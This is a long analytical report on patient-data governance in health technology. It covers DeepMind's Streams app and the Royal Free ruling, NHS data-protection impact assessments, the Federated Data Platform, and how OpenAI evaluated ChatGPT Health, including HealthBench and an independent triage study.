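Two evaluations came out in July 2019. *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management* (Connell, Montgomery and colleagues, 2019) studied patients who already had a kidney injury when they reached the emergency department. *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 1)* (Connell, Raine and colleagues, 2019) studied patients who developed one in hospital, and also looked at costs. Suleyman, King and other DeepMind staff co-wrote both papers, though an independent committee reviewed the analyses.

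The researchers compared the Royal Free Hospital from May to September 2017, when staff were using Streams, with the same hospital from May 2016 to January 2017. They also tracked Barnet Hospital, which belongs to the same trust but did not have the app, to help distinguish the effect of Streams from a general improvement in care. Their main measure was whether a patient's creatinine had returned to within 20% of its usual level by discharge.

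The study found no jump in recovery in either group. The odds ratio, where 1 means no change, was 1.03 for emergency patients and 1.00 for the others. But the margins of error were wide. For emergency patients, the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.56 to 1.87, so the study was too small to rule out a large benefit or a large harm. Recovery among emergency patients improved gradually at the Royal Free, but not significantly more than at Barnet. The estimates suggested fewer deaths within 30 days among emergency patients and slightly more among the others, but either result could have been chance.

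Staff did get better at recognising the injury. Before Streams, they missed it in 33 of the 266 emergency cases that the researchers reviewed (12.4%), compared with 8 of 242 afterwards (3.3%). They also stopped or adjusted kidney-damaging drugs about an hour sooner, although treatment for sepsis and blockages did not get significantly faster. A specialist typically looked at an alert within 11.5 minutes in the emergency department and 14 minutes elsewhere, but there were no earlier figures for comparison. The researchers had no data from Barnet on any of this, so the evidence is weaker than it is for recovery.

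The average cost of an admission fell by £2,123 more at the Royal Free than at Barnet. Digital Health's *DeepMind’s Streams app saves £2,000 per patient, peer review finds* (2019) put the saving in its headline, but the figure leaves out the cost of the technology. Connell and colleagues calculated that the hospital would save money overall if the technology cost less than about £1,600 per admission. It probably did, since the Irish Times' *UK health authority broke law in giving patient data to Google DeepMind* mentions reports that the Royal Free would pay only if it needed more than £15,000 of support in a month.

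It is also hard to tell how much of any benefit came from the app, because the hospital introduced it together with a specialist response team and a treatment protocol. Connell and colleagues cite an earlier randomised trial in which text-message alerts about kidney injury, without such a team, made no difference to patients.

Google decided to shut Streams down in 2021. According to Olsen's *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams*, nearly all the NHS trusts that had used the app had reportedly stopped by then, although the Royal Free planned to keep it for the near future. Google wanted to concentrate on Care Studio, a tool for searching health records that American hospitals were piloting. The shutdown casts some doubt on the claim that Streams was too urgent to wait for a review, though it doesn't prove that the app was useless, since a company can drop a good product for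 business reasons.

### Safety tests need real records

A hospital that tests an app only on invented patients may not learn how the app handles the gaps and errors in real records until someone's care depends on it. In its July 2016 letter to the National Data Guardian, Royal Free London called testing on live data "a clinical safety requirement" under an NHS standard that hospitals had to meet before authorising any new IT system. David Myers, a patient governor who had been a kidney patient for 25 years, said he would expect thorough testing before anyone used a new service on him.

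The law firm Hogan Lovells points out that the ICO never ruled that tests cannot use personal data. The ICO said the question needed more thought, in a data protection impact assessment.

The argument is sound, but it justifies much less than what the Royal Free did. Some of the testing did not need real patient data. Connell and colleagues report that users tried the app's design with mock data, and a check on the wireless connection could have used mock data too. The prototype produced alerts at only one of the trust's three hospitals. Staff there might have needed older results from the other two, but only for people who were in the building during the thirteen days of tests.

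Google says it built its American search tool before it had any of Ascension's records, so it needed them only to adapt a tool that already worked.

### The hospital is in charge, and the contract is standard

Shaukat described hospital groups like Ascension as "the stewards of the data", with Google providing services on their behalf. DeepMind likewise stressed that it was only a processor. The idea behind this is sensible, because a hospital knows its patients and answers to them, and a supplier that second-guessed every instruction would be slow and somewhat presumptuous.

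But even if the hospital is in charge and must carry out the check, the supplier still has to wait for it. This argument also assumes that the hospital has given clear instructions, and DeepMind conceded that the first contract was too vague about the project.

That vagueness came up again when a patient, Andrew Prismall, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of about 1.6 million people. The claim failed before trial. 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers whose members represented him, notes that the contract entitled the companies to use the data for more than developing Streams. According to the judge's summary in *Andrew Prismall v Google UK Limited & Anor* (Williams, 2023), Google's position was that it had pursued only the kidney alerts. That may well be true, but the company would then have chosen that limit itself rather than following the hospital's instruction.

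The hospital also relied on DeepMind when it explained itself. In the July 2016 letter, the hospital assured the National Data Guardian that DeepMind was under its control, and said at the start that it had worked with DeepMind on the answers. Working together was reasonable for technical questions, but it makes the hospital's answer about who was in charge less reassuring.

Ascension and Google also argued that their arrangement was legal and ordinary. Ascension said all the work complied with HIPAA, and Shaukat called such agreements "standard practice in healthcare". The American Medical Association's *Google-Ascension deal comes as concerns rise on use of health data* describes business associate agreements as a long-standing and legal way to share identifiable records. Advisory Board (2019) reported that privacy experts thought the project appeared to comply with HIPAA.

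This reason has held up best on its own terms. But the senators who wrote to Google had complained that patients neither knew about the transfer nor consented to it, and it is not much of an answer to say that the law doesn't require either. Ascension's head of strategy, Conrado (2019), insisted in *Technology that improves patients’ lives, caregivers’ experience* that the work had been "anything but secret", but he was referring to an earnings call and staff briefings. Shaukat said the project had a code name partly because some of the tools were still in early testing, but outside questions are most useful at that stage because the answers can still change the product.

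Standard practice can also be unlawful. The Royal Free said that NHS hospitals routinely test new systems on real patient data, but the ICO still ruled against the trust. A lawful contract is also not evidence that a product works, as hospitals found after buying Epic's first sepsis model.

### Emergencies and launch dates

None of the companies or hospitals in these cases seems to have publicly defended a missing check by citing an emergency or a launch date. The case for skipping a check would be strongest in an epidemic, when results that arrive six months late may be worthless. Yet the NHS still had advisers review the agreement when it gathered GP records for Covid-19 research. Problems arose later, with Foresight. An emergency can justify a shorter review at the start, but someone still has to do the full review once the emergency ends.

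Acute kidney injury was a serious problem in 2015 but not a sudden one. NHS England had sent hospitals its algorithm the year before.

Launch dates are easier to move than they seem. Google cancelled its release of the chest X-rays two days before it was due, and researchers got a cleaned-up set from NIH later that year.

### The Information Commissioner's answer

Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, published *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case* alongside the ruling, as advice to other hospitals. She welcomed signs that the trial had gone well and accepted that some people might consider the loss of privacy small compared with the benefits. But it struck her most that the shortcomings "were avoidable".

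Her first lesson was that hospitals do not have to choose between privacy and innovation. Her second was that they should not "dive in too quickly" and should do a privacy impact assessment while planning a project, when the findings can still change it. Her third was that being able to process a vast dataset in the cloud does not justify using all of it, especially in a trial. Her last was that they should know and follow the law, with early advice from the ICO or another expert.

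Events supported the first lesson, since the Royal Free met all the ICO's demands without switching Streams off. The last lesson was harder to follow than Denham made it sound. She later said she knew of no guidance specifically on this problem. In 2019, Caldicott wrote that people introducing new technology were "eager to do the right thing" but often could not tell what it was. The second and third lessons needed much less legal knowledge, since anyone at the hospital could have asked why a kidney app needed records of broken bones.

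### How long do reviews take?

Researchers have complained for years about how slowly the NHS approves their work, often with good reason. Snooks, Hutchings and colleagues (2012), in *Bureaucracy stifles medical research in Britain*, describe three trials that suffered "lengthy and costly delays" under a system that was supposed to have become simpler. Others have measured the delays:

- In *One stop or full stop?*, from 2010, five hospital trusts took between 86 and 126 working days to give permission after the ethics committee had approved the study. The whole process took 202 working days, or about nine months. Only two of 14 primary care trusts had given permission by 105 working days, so the researchers abandoned that part of the study.
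- In *Experiences of recruiting to a pilot trial of Cardiac Rehabilitation*, the ethics committee gave a favourable opinion about a month after the application. The three hospitals then took 45, 331 and 359 days from the original application. At the slowest, the request had gone to the wrong person.
- In *Conducting adult social care research in the UK*, governance reviews took 27 months, and the lead researcher's inbox held 207 emails about them.

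*Opening research sites in multicentre clinical trials within the UK* cites a 2013 parliamentary report that called separate approvals from each NHS trust the biggest barrier to starting trials and one cause of a 22% fall in the number of UK trials between 2007 and 2011.

These cases are probably worse than average, because researchers seldom write papers about approvals that went smoothly, and several are more than ten years old. But they show that reviewing a project to protect patients can take longer than the project itself.

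Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many patients such delays harm, but the Streams results allow a very rough one. The Royal Free Hospital had 439 confirmed emergency cases of kidney injury in the 18 weeks of the evaluation, or about 24 a week. If Streams cut the share that staff missed from 12.4% to 3.3%, each week without it left about two more patients with an unrecognised injury. The true number could be quite different, because the researchers deliberately reviewed as many severe cases as mild ones, and most real cases are mild. They also could not show that patients did better as a result of Streams. Even so, two more missed cases a week would matter, and reviewers should know that before they spend an extra month on a form.

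### How many days would the missing checks have taken?

The Royal Free and DeepMind boasted in November 2016 that they had gone from an idea to a prototype in just over a year. No regulator objected to that speed. A team can write code quickly, meet nurses often and fix faults the same day, and still ask permission before using anyone's records.

One shortcut did mix the two kinds of speed. The hospital already had a secure feed sending patient data to University College London for an earlier kidney project. According to Williams's summary of Google's evidence, the hospital thought it more efficient to redirect this feed to DeepMind than to close it and set up a new one. This was a sensible way to save engineering time, but it sent patients' records to a different organisation, which is the kind of change a privacy assessment is supposed to catch.

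The parties also agreed on how many old records to share before they knew whether all of them were usable. The agreement covered five years of past data, but Google's witness said that much of the older material was too poor in quality or in the wrong format, so the hospital sent no more than four years' worth.

A few people could have completed the privacy assessment properly in a week or two, since the later version was only six pages long. Outside reviews would have taken longer. The cardiac rehabilitation trial got its ethics opinion in about a month, and the ICO now aims to answer a formal consultation within eight weeks, or fourteen in complex cases. Done one after the other, these steps would take between three and four and a half months. The Confidentiality Advisory Group would have needed some time too. The slowest step in the published examples was getting permission from each hospital,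 but that would probably have been quicker here because the only hospital trust involved wanted the app.

The hospital was still working with the MHRA on device registration on 1 July 2016. Connell and colleagues date the registration to 30 August, so the last part of the process took about two months.

The project had plenty of time for all this. According to the ICO's dates, DeepMind held the records for 26 days before the first test. Nobody tested the app on live data in the twelve weeks between the February and May trials, and it did not go live until about fourteen months after the transfer. The outside reviews could have run while DeepMind was building the app with mock data. In the worst case, with each day of review delaying the launch by a day, staff would have missed a kidney injury in perhaps 30 to 40 more emergency patients. With some planning, that number could have been close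 to zero.

Skipping the checks did not save the hospital much time. The ICO opened its investigation in May 2016 and did not close the case until July 2019.

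## Which reviews would have caught each problem?

The Royal Free saved little time by skipping reviews, but doing them would have helped only if they had found problems. An ordinary review probably would have caught about half of the failures in these cases. The other half would have been harder to catch, including one where the ICO and the National Data Guardian both reviewed a document that was wrong about who could see patients' records.

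### Four conditions for catching a problem

After a scandal, it is easy to name a form that someone should have filled in. A fairer test is whether the review would have met four conditions:

1. It examined the thing that failed. The only outside check before the Royal Free sent its records to DeepMind covered computer security, but the trouble was with the legal basis and the amount of data.
2. It was due before the harm. The Royal Free began its privacy impact assessment about a week after signing the contract.
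3. The reviewer had accurate information. In its assessment of part of the Federated Data Platform, NHS England left out the contractors who could see identifiable records.
4. Somebody could stop or change the project because of it. In 2016, Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, could only advise the Royal Free.

In the table, "likely" means that a competent reviewer would probably have found the fault in time. "Partly" means that the review would have caught only some of the problem, or caught it only if the reviewer had asked an unusual question. These ratings are judgements, since nobody can test what a better review form would have caught in 2015.

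| Failure | Review that fits | When it was due | Was it done? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data wider than the purpose (Streams) | Privacy impact assessment, with an outside reader | Before the contract and transfer in 2015 | Late, and it ignored the old records | Likely |
| No notice to patients (Streams, Project Nightingale) | Privacy impact assessment | Before each transfer | Too late for Streams; HIPAA did not require notice for Nightingale | Partly |
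| Unregistered device tests (Streams) | Registration with the MHRA | Before the first live test in December 2015, according to critics | In August 2016 | Likely |
| Incomplete de-identification (NIH chest X-rays) | De-identification check by people who did not prepare the images | Before NIH gave Google the images | Staff missed some details; NIH caught them before publication | Partly |
| Widened purpose (Foresight) | Review of the individual project by outside advisers and GPs' representatives | Before training began | Only for the wider research programme | Likely |
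| Inaccurate DPIA (Federated Data Platform) | Outside review of the DPIA | Before approval in July 2025, and after any change in access | Yes, before approval | No |
| Poor performance at new sites (Epic's first sepsis model) | External validation, or a silent trial at each hospital | Before staff received alerts | Not until hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model | Likely |
| Wrong target variable (cost algorithm) | External validation that also compares the health of patients with equal scores | Before health systems used the scores | Only once the algorithm was in wide use | Partly |

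### Why the verdicts differ

An outside reviewer could have questioned the amount of data in Streams without understanding the software. Powles and Hodson suggested loading a patient's history only after that patient had the creatinine test that starts the algorithm. If the Royal Free had replied that its systems could not supply records on demand, the reviewer could have asked for a smaller copy of the data until the app was ready for use.

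It is harder to say what the Confidentiality Advisory Group would have decided. Powles and Hodson thought the group could have made much of the project lawful. But they doubted that section 251, which allows the use of records without consent in some circumstances, covered copying a whole hospital's records to help some of its patients. Either way, the hospital would have had to justify the number of records or reduce it.

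The lack of device registration was the easiest problem to catch, because the MHRA could have settled the question in 2015 if anyone had asked. DeepMind acknowledged that the NHS algorithm in Streams could miss kidney injuries, misjudge their severity or flag patients who had none. But registration was a self-registration process, and the hospital would not have learned from it how often these errors happened.

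The Royal Free could have given patients notice, as another English project did. In 2015, hospitals in Bristol, North Somerset and South Gloucestershire were setting up Connecting Care, which linked several providers' patient records. According to Powles and Hodson, the project wrote to everyone in the area to explain who was involved and why, and to let them opt out. The Royal Free pointed out its own opt-out only in May 2016, after the press coverage.

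A review would still have only partly caught the lack of notice to patients, because reviewers need a rule to judge a project against. HIPAA did not require Ascension to tell patients about Google's involvement, so a compliance review could have passed Project Nightingale even if no patient had been notified.

NIH's phone call about the chest X-rays came closest in these cases to a successful last-minute check. Its rating is still only "partly" because Google already had the images.

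According to medConfidential, NHS England's advisory group later declined to support most of the projects that the programme's own board had approved. That does not prove the group would have rejected Foresight, but it suggests that a project-level review was more than a formality.

External validation would probably have exposed the weakness of Epic's sepsis model, and a hospital that finds such a weakness can leave the alerts off. But the findings protect other hospitals only if they act on them, and Harris Health switched on the old version of the model even after the Michigan study.

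The cost algorithm could have passed an ordinary accuracy test, so its reviewer would also have had to question the choice of target.

### A wrong document with many reviewers

The Federated Data Platform gets the only "no", although several reviewers examined its DPIA. The revision history in NHS England's *FDP Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2025) lists 20 versions in fifteen weeks, with comments from the National Data Guardian in April 2025 and from the ICO in May. NHS England's data protection officer and a senior official responsible for information risk then reviewed the document.

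On the day of final approval, the team was still adding details about access to data on how organisations submit their records. Yet the approved version stated that only NHS England staff with a genuine need would have access to the area with identifiable data.

The form has a section on outside companies that process the data, and it mentions engineers among the people with access to the workspaces, so a reviewer could have asked who employed the engineers. But reviewers of a 48-page document mostly have to trust its author on facts like this.

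Comparing the DPIA with a list of the accounts that had access would have been a better check. If contractors already had access in 2025, the comparison would have made the mistake obvious. If they got it later, somebody needed to repeat the comparison then. Digital Health's *Palantir to be granted ‘unlimited access’ to NHS patient data* (2026) describes the new administrative role as a shift away from approving access case by case, and a change of that kind should reopen an assessment. NHS England already audits access every month, so it was well placed to do this.

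Ministers relied on the assessments too. On 28 May, Preet Kaur Gill, then the health innovation minister, told Parliament in a written answer, *NHS: Databases* (2026), that officials had maintained the platform's DPIAs to reflect its design and operation. About three weeks later she apologised to MPs. Digital Health reported in *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* (2026) that she called the problem a documentation error that had not affected the platform's access controls or safeguards.

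Gill was right that a wrong sentence does not give anyone access to a database, but reviewers who read that no contractors could see the records had no reason to ask how many could or whether they all needed to. When NHS England corrected the DPIA, it also began reviewing permissions to reduce suppliers' access wherever that was safe and practical. It might have done this a year earlier if the reviewers had seen an accurate version.

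### DeepMind's research with Moorfields and UCLH

The best comparison with the Royal Free project is another DeepMind project. In July 2015, the same month the Royal Free's clinicians approached the company, an eye doctor at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London asked DeepMind whether machine learning could diagnose two diseases that damage eyesight. The project would give the company a million anonymised eye scans.

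Moorfields approved work on anonymised data in October 2015. The first part of the approval for pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, came in June 2016, when the researchers also published their protocol. The public announcement followed in July. Powles and Hodson, who report these dates, severely criticised the Royal Free deal but credited DeepMind with getting research approval for the Moorfields work before it began.

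A second project, with University College London Hospitals (UCLH), used 700 anonymised scans to speed up radiotherapy planning for head and neck cancer. It received approval in April 2016 and published its protocol in August.

DeepMind was therefore able to wait for a review. In the month Moorfields approved the use of anonymised scans, the Royal Free started a privacy assessment for a contract it had already signed. The main difference was that the parties classed the eye project, like DeepMind's separate kidney research, as research, but classed Streams as care.

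The comparison is imperfect, though, because anonymisation was always going to be easier at Moorfields. An eye scan can help to train a model without a name attached, but a kidney alert is useless if the doctor doesn't know which patient it is about. The first approval also came from the hospital itself, which wanted the project to happen.

The research approvals dealt with whether DeepMind should have the data at all, the problem that did the most damage to Streams, but left much else open. The ethics review at Moorfields covered the risk of harm to patients but not wider questions, such as whether doctors would lose skills or DeepMind would gain an unfair advantage over competitors. Peer reviewers still had questions about consent and how the algorithms would work. By October 2016, the hospitals and DeepMind had not published their agreements.

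Later research at Moorfields went through more outside bodies. The study behind *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images* got ethics approval on 1 August 2018, and six weeks later it had the Confidentiality Advisory Group's support and the Health Research Authority's final approval. Moorfields checked that the de-identification had worked. If Streams had followed this route, at least two outside bodies would have considered the data before DeepMind received it.

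### What studies of DPIAs have found

Famous failures can't show how well DPIAs usually work, because plans that a reviewer scales down rarely make the news. Researchers have studied DPIAs more broadly, but mostly by asking the people who carry them out.

*Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 45 studies and found little evidence that privacy impact assessments work. Only four studies used surveys, and most of the 28 qualitative studies gave too little detail about how researchers collected or analysed their data.

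The studies do report that teams can fix problems more cheaply if they find them early, and that an assessment makes teams justify the data they collect. But staff also do assessments late, or just to get them out of the way. Assessors, whether employees or consultants, may be reluctant to annoy the organisation that pays them.

For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra interviewed 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries. For *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox* (2026), Hansen, Runge and colleagues surveyed 29 people who had worked on DPIAs. Both samples are small, and people who agree to discuss DPIAs probably take them more seriously than most, so ordinary practice may be worse than these studies suggest.

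Much of what Wairimu and colleagues' interviewees describe also happened in the NHS cases. Five of them said that organisations mostly do data protection impact assessments as an afterthought, which is how the Royal Free did its assessment of Streams. Another warned that staff can avoid a full assessment by answering "no" to a broad question, such as whether a project uses personal data. The Streams assessment contained a similar "no" to a question about new arrangements for access.

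Suppliers are another weak point. About 25 of Hansen and colleagues' respondents said they ask outside processors for information, but only four include them in the assessment team. One of Wairimu and colleagues' interviewees complained that suppliers' own assessments are often deliberately vague. The Federated Data Platform's DPIA was wrong about suppliers' staff, and its list of the people NHS England consulted does not mention Palantir. If Palantir's engineers already had access, they could have spotted the mistake at once.

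Many organisations also don't review a DPIA when the process it covers changes. Only 17 of the 29 respondents said they do, and two never review theirs at all. Hansen and colleagues point out that on a strict reading of the GDPR, the 12 who do not review after a change would be breaking the law. Even so, 17 respondents rated their DPIAs good or very good, and only one called them poor.

None of these studies measured how many problems a DPIA catches. To find out, researchers could give assessors descriptions of projects with known faults and count how many of the faults they find.

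Germany's Covid-19 contact-tracing app comes a little closer to such a test, because an independent group of experts had already done its own DPIA for apps of this kind. *Analysis and Constructive Criticism of the Official Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) argues that the risks the experts had identified still applied. The official DPIA, by contrast, seemed to draw on general knowledge of IT security, and it did not consistently consider how the organisations running the app might themselves infringe people's rights.

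The German critics of one app argue that a DPIA has to cover the whole use of the data, whereas the app's official DPIA concentrated on a technical component. The Royal Free also paid more attention to encryption and lost phones than to whether DeepMind should have the records. NHS England's DPIA has a similar weakness. It leaves each flow of data to a separate assessment, and some of those were unfinished when NHS England wrote it. Dividing up the review of a big platform is practical, but it makes it harder for any one reviewer to see the whole project.

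Other kinds of committee might not have done better. An ethics committee that considers harm to patients, as at Moorfields, has little reason to check who has a login. A hospital committee that approves AI tools could insist on a silent trial, like the one Mass General Brigham ran for Epic's newer sepsis model, but it would need people who can analyse the results.

### Approval and public trust

Foresight and the Federated Data Platform both had outside reviews and still lost the trust of many doctors and patients. In her July 2026 update, Nicola Byrne, the current National Data Guardian, wrote that an NHS data project has to be a "trust project" first and a technical one second, because public confidence, transparency and accountability had decided whether earlier projects succeeded.

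Reviews miss problems partly because the people most likely to object seldom take part. Only five of Hansen and colleagues' 29 respondents include representatives of the people whose data they use. Eleven of Wairimu and colleagues' interviewees said that such people rarely or never take part. One cited the expense, since a company may hold data on millions of people, but a review doesn't need to consult them all. For Foresight, consulting the GPs' representatives would have been a good start.

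DeepMind appointed its own panel of nine independent reviewers. They first met in June 2016, seven months after the records began to arrive, and had published no minutes by the end of January 2017. Powles and Hodson doubted that people DeepMind had chosen would fundamentally oppose it. The panel later criticised the first contract as unclear, so it was somewhat more independent than they had feared, but by then DeepMind had held the data for well over a year.

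### What could reviewers have known at the time?

By 2017, critics of Streams had the contract, replies to freedom of information requests and a year of press coverage. A reviewer in 2015 would have had an eight-page agreement, an enthusiastic hospital and an app that might save lives, and would quite possibly have approved Streams.

The regulators' behaviour in 2016 gives some support to this view. Powles and Hodson complained that, more than a year into the deal, no regulator had publicly objected, although the ICO was investigating. In October 2016, the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, declined to comment on the transfer but broadly supported experiments with big data that would improve care without undermining confidentiality.

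But the main questions about Streams had been raised before. Caldicott had reviewed the NHS's handling of patient information in 2013. The government's care.data scheme for sharing patient data then failed publicly, and Caldicott's office responded with recommendations. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics published a report in 2015. As Powles and Hodson read these reports, patients should be able to understand when and why others use their data, and have a realistic choice about it. Someone who knew about care.data would probably have asked what the Royal Free's patients had been told.

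Hindsight is a bigger problem for some of the other cases. The advisers who reviewed the Covid-19 data agreement in 2020 could not have assessed a model built on Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, but somebody should have reviewed the project again when it changed. A careful reviewer could easily have missed the flaw in the cost algorithm before Obermeyer and colleagues explained it in 2019, though it seems obvious now.

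The people who prepared the chest X-rays have less of an excuse, because they left dates in the images in 2017, years after HIPAA listed exact dates as identifiers.

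## How were frontier labs' own health products checked before release?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, when technology companies had a decade of disputes over patient data to learn from. It asked users for permission to see their records, told them in advance how it would use the records, and had hundreds of doctors help assess its models. But its launch announcements gave no test results for the finished product. Outside researchers began testing it two days after the launch and found that it often told people with either of two dangerous conditions to see a doctor within a day or two rather than go to hospital at once.

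### What the products do with medical records

ChatGPT Health began as a separate space within ChatGPT, open to a small group of early users. They could connect Apple Health and wellness apps such as MyFitnessPal, and Americans could also connect hospital records. OpenAI promised in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) not to train its foundation models on conversations in this space, and said that health information would "never flow back" into a user's other chats. People in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK could not join.

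OpenAI started with a small group, as in a staged release, but did not say what results it needed before letting in more people. It expected to open the product to everyone eligible within weeks, but did not do so until 23 July.

By then OpenAI had dropped the separate space for health chats. According to its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 70% of early users' health conversations had taken place outside that space, so OpenAI let ChatGPT use connected records in any chat if the user agreed. Someone with a food allergy could ask for a restaurant recommendation without first moving to the health section. This is convenient, but it reversed a privacy protection that OpenAI had advertised six months earlier. OpenAI did keep early users' old health chats in a separate project with the original limits.

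In July, ChatGPT asked before using the records unless the user chose to always allow it. This changed in September, and new connections now follow the user's general plugin setting, according to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*. The default setting is "Allow low-risk actions". A stricter option in the same menu allows only reading, so the default presumably lets ChatGPT read a new user's records without asking each time. Foresight's purpose also seemed to expand after its reviewers had approved the wider programme, though OpenAI at least published each change and lets users reverse this one.

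OpenAI still promises not to use connected records, or conversations that draw on them, to train its foundation models or target advertisements. If a user disconnects an account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything ChatGPT has already repeated in a conversation stays there until the user deletes the conversation.

The product is now available only in the United States. It accepts records from hospitals that use Epic, the company that developed the sepsis model, or its competitor Oracle Health, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. The July launch was for adults, but the help page now has instructions for parents on turning the feature off on a teenager's linked account, which implies that some teenagers can use it.

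OpenAI sells separate products to hospitals and doctors. In September it announced tools that let healthcare organisations connect ChatGPT to authorised patient records (Broderick, 2026, *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*).

Other frontier labs have also introduced health products. Anthropic began letting paying American users connect health records to Claude in January 2026, and Microsoft announced Copilot Health in March. Google aimed its November launch at hospitals.

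### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI says more than 260 doctors who have practised in 60 countries helped it work out what makes a health answer useful or harmful. By January they had given feedback on model answers more than 600,000 times. Some of this work went into HealthBench, a public test that OpenAI released in 2025.

HealthBench contains 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,562 scoring criteria that doctors wrote, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each criterion adds or subtracts points, and an answer's score is the share of possible points it earns.

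Suppose a user writes that her father has chest pain and is sweating. The doctors might give 10 points for telling her to call an ambulance and 5 for asking when the pain began. They might subtract 8 for suggesting an indigestion tablet. An answer that recommends both the ambulance and the tablet earns 2 points out of a possible 15, or 13%.

GPT-4.1, an AI model, does the marking. OpenAI found that the model agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. That level of agreement is good enough to compare two models, but it does not make any single mark reliable, because doctors often disagree.

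A harder version, HealthBench Professional, followed in April 2026. It tests answers to clinicians' questions, and about a third of its examples come from red-teaming, in which doctors looked for weaknesses in the models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians, while doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. *InclusionMed* (2026), which used the test's 525 cases to compare models, notes that the score is adjusted for length because longer answers can influence automated marking.

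These are serious tests, and OpenAI published them, so its competitors and critics can use them. But an average score can hide rare, dangerous mistakes. A model that explains thousands of cholesterol results well will still score high even if it tells a few people with failing lungs to go home.

### What OpenAI published about its checks

OpenAI published more about its models than about the product people use. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model it gives free users, has a section on HealthBench. In June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that, in a comparison covering 3,500 responses, a panel of doctors rated this model's answers above those written by other doctors. The panel also found that the model missed warning signs less often.

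OpenAI also said that the share of health answers with at least one possible factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. It did not give the starting rate. The fall could have been from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%, a large difference for a service that handles billions of health messages a week.

OpenAI published much less about the finished product. It said in July that physicians had "extensively tested" Health in ChatGPT with connected data before release. It did not say how many conversations they tested, how many answers were unsafe or what result would have delayed the launch. OpenAI also has people try to make ChatGPT leak health information through other connected apps, but its announcements don't include the results.

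OpenAI was more forthcoming about ChatGPT for Clinicians. HLTH (2026) reported that doctors had tested nearly 7,000 conversations before that launch and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, which leaves roughly 28 that fell short. Oddly, OpenAI gave a failure rate to doctors, the users best able to spot a bad answer, but not to patients.

Paul Henman, an academic whom Medical Brief quoted after the first independent test, said it was unclear how OpenAI had trained ChatGPT Health, what guardrails it had added and what warnings it gave users. He slightly overstated the problem, since OpenAI had published HealthBench and said the product was not for diagnosis or treatment. But he was right that outsiders could not tell how the product differed from its underlying model.

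### The first independent test

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how well ChatGPT Health performed at triage, which means judging how urgent a medical problem is. Mount Sinai, the New York health system where the researchers work, described the study in *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* as the first independent safety evaluation of the product.

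Researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added details such as test results. They put each version to ChatGPT Health 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced barriers to care, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. This produced 960 responses between 9 and 11 January.

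ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). Three doctors had already agreed on the right answers using medical guidelines. Half of the versions had a single right answer, and in the other half the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring letters. The results for the first half were:

| Right answer | Responses | Correct | Too low | Too high |
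|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

Some summaries got these numbers wrong. For example, epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) presents 35% and 48% as error rates, but they are the shares that ChatGPT Health got right.

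The alarming 51.6% figure comes from just two illnesses: an asthma attack that an inhaler had only partly relieved, and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 answers that were too low. ChatGPT Health identified the warning signs but then discounted them, for instance because the patient could still speak in full sentences. When the researchers later tested four classic emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, all 128 responses were correct.

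Reassurance from friends or family had less effect than some headlines suggested. In the cases with two acceptable answers, 13.3% of responses changed with reassurance, compared with 3.3% without it, but only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care. In the clear-cut cases that needed a doctor within two days or sooner, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency slightly less often when somebody had played the symptoms down, though the difference could have been chance.

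The most worrying result may be that ChatGPT Health showed its crisis support message inconsistently, though this got less attention. The message is supposed to appear for people at risk of suicide, but it appeared in only 41 of 224 responses across seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts. For one patient who had thought of a method, it appeared in all 16 responses when the researchers described only the symptoms, and in none when they added test results. It never appeared for two other patients who had thought of a method, but it appeared in 23 of 32 responses for a patient who had not.

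### Did the test format cause the failures?

According to Pulse, OpenAI replied that it welcomed independent research but that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The company also said it continuously updates the model.

The journal's reviewers had already questioned the prompt, which told ChatGPT Health to rely only on the message and to pick a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. One reviewer thought real patients would not write like this, and later objected that 960 responses were less impressive than they sounded because most of the variations hardly affected the answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that a fixed format made the results comparable. They admitted that they had not tried other wordings and that an open conversation might produce more cautious, conditional advice.

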